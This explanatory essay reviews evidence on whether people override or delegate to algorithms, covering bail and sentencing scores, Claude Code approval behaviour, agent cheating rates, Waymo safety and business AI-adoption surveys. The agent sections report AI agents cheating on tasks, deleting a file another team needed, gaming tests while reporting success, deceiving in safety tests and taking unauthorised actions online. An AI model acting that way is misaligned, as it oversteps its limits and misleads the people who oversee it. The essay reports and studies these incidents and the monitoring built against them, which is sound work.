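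The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book. A formula did at least as well as the professionals in all of them, once we correct a statistical error in one. Grove and colleagues' full analysis, published in 2000, pooled 136 studies of predictions as varied as diagnoses, business failures and parole violations. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the people were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. They counted a difference as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the people had all the information the formula used, and more.

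When a formula and human judgement are equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

An experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg suggests why people predict less accurately than statistical models. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. Every model predicted the real diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's own rules more consistently.

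Most professionals nevertheless kept relying on their own judgement. Grove and Meehl answer 17 of their objections, among them that clinicians already use both methods, that a formula from another clinic may not fit their patients, that statistics describe groups and not individuals, and that formulas are dehumanising. To the first, they reply that a dean's committee and an equation will sometimes disagree about an applicant, and the dental school can't both admit and reject the same person. They find a few objections plausible, including "broken leg" cases, in which a person knows a rare but decisive fact that the formula lacks. (A formula that correctly predicts weekly trips to the cinema will fail for someone who has just broken a leg.)

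Grove and Meehl blame the resistance mainly on poor scientific education. They also mention fear of unemployment, threatened self-image, attachment to theories and a general dislike of being beaten by computers. These are opinions unsupported by a survey. Only some of the reasons amount to distrust, since a social worker who fears losing the job to a formula may believe that the formula works well.

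### Outcomes that nobody observes

The early studies compared how well people and formulas predicted the same outcomes. It is harder to judge whether someone was right to override an algorithm in a real case, because no one learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, or whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial. The judge detains 20 of them and releases the other 80, of whom 12 (15%) miss a court date or get arrested again. If the judge had released all 100, that rate would have been between 12%, if all 20 had behaved, and 32%, if none had. Since 15% falls within that range, we can't tell from the records whether the overrides helped.

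Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that between 0% and 98% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm, depending on what the researchers assumed about the people in jail.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed that range by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Judges in the same court see similar defendants but release different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, one judge releases 80%, of whom 10% commit misconduct, and another releases 90%, of whom 12% do. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for the whole group, including defendants whom stricter judges detained. The researchers repeated this at many risk scores, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not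 seem less accurate merely for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

Researchers can also randomise which cases a judge sees with a risk score. Suppose that without the score, a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 14 reoffend and 56 don't. With the score, the judge releases 75 of another 100, of whom 14 reoffend and 61 don't. We don't know how many people in either group would have stayed out of trouble if released, but random assignment makes the number about equal. The judge therefore detained about five fewer people unnecessarily with the score. This comparison estimates the difference in errors, but not the error rate with or without the score. It works only if showing the judge the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision.

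Neither method shows what the judge was trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, call this the omitted payoff problem. A judge may base a sentence on how much punishment someone deserves as well as how likely they are to reoffend. A researcher who scores only the prediction will mistake the judge's concern with deserved punishment for an error in predicting reoffending.

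### How often overriding helps

Bail is a good setting for evaluating overrides of algorithmic advice because the law often limits what judges may consider. Angelova and colleagues studied a large American city where judges were supposed to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020.

The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention, harsh overrides slightly outnumbered lenient ones.

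The judges' discretion to override the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at their existing release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than random overrides would have. The judges still took the advice into account, since release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

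A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a different result. Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the trial was the first real-world randomised test of how such scores affect judges' decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial.

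| Share of cases | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Most of the agreement between judges and the algorithm's score would have occurred without the advice. Decisions matched the score 70% of the time when judges had not seen it, and 5.6 percentage points more often when they had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the score, but it is the rate for judges who did not.

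In Dane County, seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Always following its recommendations would have made them worse at predicting who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither. Overruling the recommendations therefore helped on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a language model, now an old one, and it did worse than the judge.

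The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so their comparison left out how strict the algorithm itself was. The Wisconsin comparison used the algorithm's recommendations unchanged. A score can rank defendants well and still lead to bad recommendations if its designers set the threshold for cash bail too low. The Wisconsin result also depends on treating all errors as equally bad. Someone who considers a violent crime much worse than an unnecessary bail payment might accept more false alarms.

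A newer Utah trial of the same instrument could help with both issues. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a method for comparing the value of decisions made by judges alone, by judges with the score and by the score alone. The researchers also recorded all the information judges had when they decided, which should make it easier to identify what judges know that isn't included in the score.

The result for hiring tests is closer to the one for bail judges. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced it at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that had the test with those that did not yet have it. An earlier version of the paper reports that new employees stayed about 15% longer after testing began. Among managers with similar applicants,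 those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires.

That comparison uses only the people each manager hired, so it avoids guessing how rejected applicants would have performed. But it gives an average relationship rather than the share of managers whose overrides helped, and staying in a job is an incomplete measure of being good at it. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, a trade-press account that puts the sample at 300,000 hires, describes the result as a contest between managers and selection by test score alone. The main finding is narrower, because it compares managers who often overruled the test with those who rarely did.

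### Overriding for other reasons

Sentencing gives judges more legitimate reasons to depart from a prediction. In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. It was meant to identify the 25% least likely to reoffend, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter sentence. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. Since the two groups had almost the same risk, any sharp difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation.

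Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who received it. Overall, they sent about as many people to jail or prison as before, because more lenient sentences for low scorers offset harsher ones for high scorers. Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable evidence that reoffending fell.

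Judges also seemed to use the score less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find it useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite it as evidence against automation bias in courts, though they want longer studies of how overrides change. The Virginia tool was easy to ignore because judges saw a ticked box reading "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", with no estimate of the chance of reoffending, and did not have to explain a decision to impose the ordinary sentence.

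Many of the judges' departures from the score involved young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge can believe that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison would be unjust.

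So whether these overrides helped depends on the purpose of sentencing. In the later published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

Judges also have to consider how a decision will affect them. Some told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency.

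Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, provides more direct evidence from bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, separate from the effect of the underlying prediction. Albright thinks this is probably because judges are less exposed to blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation.

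Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. It is unlikely that their opinion of the algorithm's accuracy rose before the vote and fell after it.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

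Discretion can also reintroduce prejudice. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this with predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. In their first experiment, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In their second, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was about equally strong for algorithmic and human advice.

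A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but without results from civil servants before the scandal, we can't rule out that they already behaved differently from other citizens.

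Real sentencing decisions show a similar pattern. In the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities grew after its introduction, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, although their estimates can't exclude a moderate one.

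### Distrust, private information or different aims?

Interviews provide the clearest expressions of distrust. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, where judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Some of this criticism may be fair. In a systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, pretrial tools scored 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so judges could well have useful information that the tools lack. Judges may also worry about their own standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

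Different aims explain the leniency towards young people in Virginia well, but they explain less about the bail judges. The law gave those judges a narrow goal, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, describe a study by Ashesh Rambachan that allowed for a wider range of aims and concluded that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk when deciding bail without the algorithm. That figure is a minimum and comes from different courts, so it doesn't contradict the figure of 90%. But it shows that researchers can prove mistakes by a much smaller share of judges when they assume less about what judges want.

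Angelova and colleagues repeated Goldberg's test on bail judges by modeling their decisions using only information that the algorithm also had. The less accurate judges did worse than the model of themselves, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the most accurate 10% did better, so they must have been using information that the model lacked.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used the rest of the file. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings that a defendant might harm someone. They also detained more low-risk defendants after someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate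 judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

For most of these judges, overconfidence in their own reading of the file fits the evidence better than a general distrust of algorithms. A judge who trusts the score will still override it if they think an out-of-state address matters more. In laboratory experiments on algorithm aversion, it was also hard to separate overconfidence from distrust.

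Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in use for predicting crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board, and most other instruments are weighted checklists similar to Burgess's. Judges might defer more to a system that could process the whole file and generate arguments for its conclusion, and they would have less information that the system lacked.

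With the present tools, a court could reduce misconduct by restricting overrides, but it would also lose the contribution of its best judges. It could not easily exempt them, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them. Experience and political affiliation don't identify them either. They were much less likely than other judges to have worked in law enforcement, but that was the only notable difference in their backgrounds.

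## Software agents and driverless cars

Software agents and driverless cars make individual decisions themselves, whereas a judge who sees a risk score still decides every case. People choose how much to delegate to the agent or car. Both also leave detailed records, since an agent's logs record which actions a person approved and a car's operator counts miles and crashes.

### What the approval logs record

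A software agent is an AI system that can act as well as answer, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent for programmers. Until August 2026, it asked the user before each such action by default. Users could also let it proceed without asking, so their settings roughly show how much they delegate.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, among people who had signed up since mid-September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, stopping it partway through about 9% of its turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of work), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

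Some of this change may reflect which users stayed. A user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study appeared in February, and people who distrusted the tool had probably given up long before reaching that number. Everyone also started with manual approval by default, so automatic approval was bound to rise as people discovered the setting.

The study reports the length of turns by date, not by the user's experience. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

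That increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic therefore thinks that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. This is the best evidence in the logs that distrust held people back, but it is not conclusive, because users may also have brought harder tasks and the product itself was improving. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling, so changes in who was using the tool also affect this measure.

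Anthropic also notes that METR estimated one of Anthropic's models could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, far longer than almost any turn. The two figures measure different things, because METR's is the time a person would need, and a model may finish the same work in minutes. METR's figure is also for a success rate of only 50%.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff therefore probably gave it more autonomy partly because it performed better.

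### Monitoring or complacency?

Experienced users both approve more and interrupt more, and Anthropic suggests that this is because they supervise differently. New users check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

People may well use their attention better by watching the whole task than by approving each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. A programmer can more easily spot a plan that won't do what they wanted than one mistaken command among dozens.

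However, the interruption rate is weak evidence of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude itself, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct Claude or add context in only about three turns out of 100. Their turns may also last longer because Claude doesn't pause for approval, which gives them more time to interrupt.

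A 97% approval rate doesn't prove complacency either, because most commands are probably harmless, just as most of the marks that radiologists dismissed were false. Researchers have to insert dangerous commands deliberately to learn whether people notice them.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline is consistent with complacency, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue".

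The company also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second piece of software checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so on this evidence, a person clicking through requests adds almost nothing to the automated check. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16.

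The testers had nothing at stake, and a programmer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Its data from real use show a similar pattern but are less reliable. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

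All of this concerns step-by-step approval, and it remains open whether experienced users are good at monitoring. Researchers could settle this with a similar experiment, by planting a mistake in the middle of a long run and recording who stops the agent. The monitoring explanation would look right if experienced users caught the mistake more often than beginners, but if they caught it less often, their extra interruptions would be little evidence of good monitoring.

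On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the software blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Even before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission requests altogether. The new default makes later logs harder to interpret, because a user who approves everything automatically may trust the agent or may never have opened the settings.

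### A company that delegates to its own AI

Anthropic has gone further in its own work. Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item on Anthropic's amended filing to sell shares to the public. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. People can't read 45 times as much code as carefully as before, so they must be reviewing much of it less closely or leaving the checking to tests and other software.

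Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters report. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and software screened every action before it ran. The software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 in all.

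Reviewing each of those billion decisions for five seconds would take about 1.4 million hours, or a month's work for more than 8,000 people. People cannot carefully approve every decision at this scale, so the company has to choose which ones a person should see.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it, so a 90% share of the code does not mean that Claude made 90% of the decisions. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. By contrast, the professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study discounted an algorithm's advice. The difference may be that an expert can describe a programming task precisely and check the result quickly, whereas a forecaster cannot check a forecast until the event happens.

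An AI developer is also a very unusual adopter. Its engineers understand the system, can get its faults fixed, and work mainly on code, which they can often test automatically. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that it relies on its own product. The headline figures are easy to misread. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a viral post that presented Claude's share of the company's code in May as the share of its engineers who had moved to agents. A few people running many agents could produce most of a firm's code while their colleagues worked much as before.

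Other professions were far behind when Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Those who hadn't may have distrusted agents, lacked the skills to use them or had little need for them. But people who use Claude seem willing to give it serious work. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes an analysis of roughly 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved delegating a consequential task.

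Anthropic's staff are the best group for separating distrust from other limits on adoption, because they had little reason to distrust Claude in general. In an earlier internal survey, they reported using Claude in 60% of their work, yet most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The rest needed active supervision and checking. For these users, reliability and the effort of checking limited full delegation much more than distrust did.

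### How often agents cheat

How much supervision an agent needs depends heavily on the model behind it. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats when it takes a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

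Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The last column below shows the chance that a model cheats at least once in ten similar tasks, if each task carries the same independent risk.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least once in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
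| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 78% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

The estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among similar models could easily change. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by this imprecision.

These rates don't show how often an agent will cheat on a firm's own work, where opportunities to cheat may be rarer or harder to spot. They also cover only cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated least. A firm would need to know which failure would harm it more. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

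Users have not simply waited for agents to improve. When Anthropic introduced its new default in August, it recommended auto mode for running models such as Opus 5 unattended for hours. Gray Swan later found that Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. An automated check that blocks destructive commands reduces the harm a cheating agent can do, but it may not detect one that games a test and reports success.

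In 2026, AI developers and evaluators disclosed incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, many during tests. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Such behaviour is hard to count. The UK AISI, the British government's AI safety body, uses a language model to search its evaluation records for cheating and treats the result as a lower bound because the model may miss some cases.

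METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from its own evaluations and other sources. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped and deceived to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is a reason to monitor the full record automatically rather than ask a user to approve each action.

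Firms responded to the incidents partly by restricting agents' access. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, which adds scrutiny but does not itself limit what an agent may do.

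Meanwhile, customers' agents gained autonomy. Later in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, with advance notice for administrators of large organisations. The company justified the mode by its test results and the longer work it allows, not as a response to the incidents. So users at first set much of the pace for agents by changing their own settings, and the supplier then set it for everyone who keeps the default. Reliability still limits how much work people can leave unchecked, but both users and the supplier gave agents more freedom.

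### How many miles would prove a car safe?

A passenger in a driverless car cannot approve each turn, so they delegate every driving decision once the ride begins. Evidence about whether to trust the car has to come from the whole fleet's record, and it takes a very long time to build a record that can show the risk of a fatal crash.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long it would take to show by test driving that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was lower than this. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could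 not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them to the public.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has since covered almost that distance, much of it with paying passengers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

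Injuries are common enough for that comparison to be informative. At the national rate that RAND used, about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been expected to cause or suffer around 208 injuries over 270 million miles. A reduction of 82% would leave about 37. Chance could not plausibly produce a difference that large. (Waymo's own comparison uses drivers in similar conditions, so its actual counts will differ.)

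Deaths are harder to compare, because human drivers would be expected to have only about three over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars have an 82% lower death rate, they would have a 41% chance of at least one death in 270 million miles, and a single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million. Whether to count one disputed death can therefore change the conclusion. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and someone in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of who caused the crash.

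The injury figure can't simply be used to estimate deaths either. Deadly crashes tend to involve higher speeds than the minor collisions that make up most injury crashes, so a car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions in city traffic and still make a rare, fatal mistake on a freeway. The company also analysed its own record and chose the human drivers for comparison, and some of its miles were driven with older versions of the software. These are reasons to want an outside analysis, but only a very large error could account for the whole 82% difference in injuries.

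Regulators let Waymo operate before there was proof of a lower death rate. If they had required that proof first, Waymo could hardly have started. Its rides then supplied most of the evidence about injuries, and its permission to operate expanded as the evidence accumulated. A company that waits for complete proof before delegating to AI can't build up permission and evidence together in this way.

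### Fear of riding and permission to drive

A survey by the motoring organisation AAA, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025), found that about six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and only 13% would trust one. Yet by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week.

The two figures are compatible because a taxi service doesn't need a majority. The United States has well over 200 million licensed drivers, so 13% of them is roughly 30 million people. They could fill half a million rides a week by each taking less than one ride a year, although most of them live where Waymo doesn't operate, and its regular customers ride much more often. Fear could still limit the service later if Waymo had to win over the wary majority in the cities it already serves. The poll also asked about an imagined ride, and people may answer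 differently once their friends have taken a real one.

In late 2026, the most visible limit on driverless cars was regulatory permission. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets.

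The state withdrew permission because of a specific fault in the cars' behaviour, not because riders stayed away. Reliability was therefore the underlying limit on freeways, even though the average safety record was good. Injury statistics would not have revealed the fault, because they don't count a car that drives into roadworks without hitting anybody.

A ban can be reasonable after a few incidents without injuries, even though human drivers do worse every day, because cars running the same software may all make the same mistake. When one human driver ignores a road closure, other drivers are no more likely to do so. Freeway speeds also make deaths more likely, and Waymo's record is weakest on deaths. If freeway rides return to their former level soon after California lifts the ban, fear was not keeping passengers off those roads.

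## What firms, workers and the public say

Waymo's taxis and Claude Code are unusual products, and most firms use neither. Surveys cover a much wider range of firms and decisions, but they usually depend on one person's account of how an organisation uses AI and why it doesn't use more.

### How many firms use AI

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a US Census Bureau survey of employers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms said they had used AI in some part of their business in the previous two weeks. Weighted by number of employees, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce.

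A few months earlier, the same survey gave a much lower rate. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used a chatbot only for its advertising could truthfully answer no. The Bureau now asks about "any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the old series grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September, which implies a rate of just under 10%. By the end of December, the new series was at about 18%. Most of that jump must come from the wording, because the rate had risen by only half as much in the whole previous year. In manufacturing, the new wording raised the measured rate from about 5% to 12%.

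The rate has changed little since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports a rate between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, with 19.8% at the start of May. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

British figures have risen faster. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026 and found that 32% had adopted AI, double the 16% of a year earlier. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a separate series for firms with ten or more staff, which it analysed in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026). Adoption in that series rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled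 their AI adoption*.

The highest European figure comes from a December 2025 survey of about 6,000 euro-area firms. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues describe the survey in a European Central Bank (ECB) paper, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, and count any use of AI, including experiments.

| Place and date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US, Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
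| US, Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| US, Nov 2025 | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| US, Nov 2025 | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | 78% |
| EU, 2025 | Firms with ten or more staff using AI (Eurostat) | 20% |
| Euro area, Dec 2025 | Firms with any use of AI | 70% |
| Euro area, Dec 2025 | Firms with "significant" use | 7% |
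| UK, Jan–Apr 2026 | Businesses using AI | 32% |
| UK, 2026 | Firms with ten or more staff using AI | 35% |

Weighting the Census Bureau's estimate by employment raises it by 14 points, which closes only about a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78% in the American figures. This suggests that Allen is wrong to attribute the gap mainly to the kinds of firm in each survey and to counting firms in one and workers in the other. Much of the rest probably comes from how people understand the question and which firms reply. Allen mentions that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI. Only about 10% of firms answered the Census Bureau's survey in the months when it asked detailed AI questions, although that was still some 117,000 firms.

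Most adopters use AI for only a few things. In the American survey, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. British adopters in the ONS series had an average of 1.6 AI tools. Staff also use AI without the firm deciding to adopt it. Workers used it for some task in 23% of American firms, more than the share of firms that reported using it as a business.

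These surveys mainly measure the first two levels of adoption, having a tool and consulting it, and cover much less about whether staff follow the advice. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the British government's report on its 2025 survey, 67% of businesses using AI said its output received significant human input or checking, and only 2% said it received none. Full delegation therefore seems rare, at least among uses managers know about.

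### The reasons firms give

American firms with no plans to use AI most often say that it doesn't apply to their business. The second most common reason is not knowing what AI can do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The Census Bureau asked for reasons only from the 56% of firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months. It did not ask the 22% that were unsure, and doubts about AI could easily be more common among them than among firms that see no use for it.

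British firms gave similar answers in 2025, when DSIT's interviewers asked 3,500 businesses what prevented them from adopting AI, now or in the past. The businesses could give several reasons, and the list did not include distrust. The most common reason was that they had not identified a use for AI (71%), followed by limited skills (60%), a lack of tools (48%), unclear regulation (28%), cost (23%) and ethical concerns (22%).

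Ethical concerns were a significant barrier for about 18% of all firms, compared with about 44% for the lack of an identified use and 36% for limited skills. Each figure is the share of firms that had the barrier multiplied by the share of those firms that rated it as significant. DSIT calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier because, although few firms had them, 80% of those that did rated them as significant.

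The European figures need even more care. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports the reasons given by firms that considered AI but did not use it. Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* gives much smaller shares from Eurostat's 2025 data, with separate figures for medium-sized and large firms.

| Reason | Firms that considered AI but did not use it | All firms with 50–249 staff |
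|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | 70.3% | 10.5% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 7.5% |
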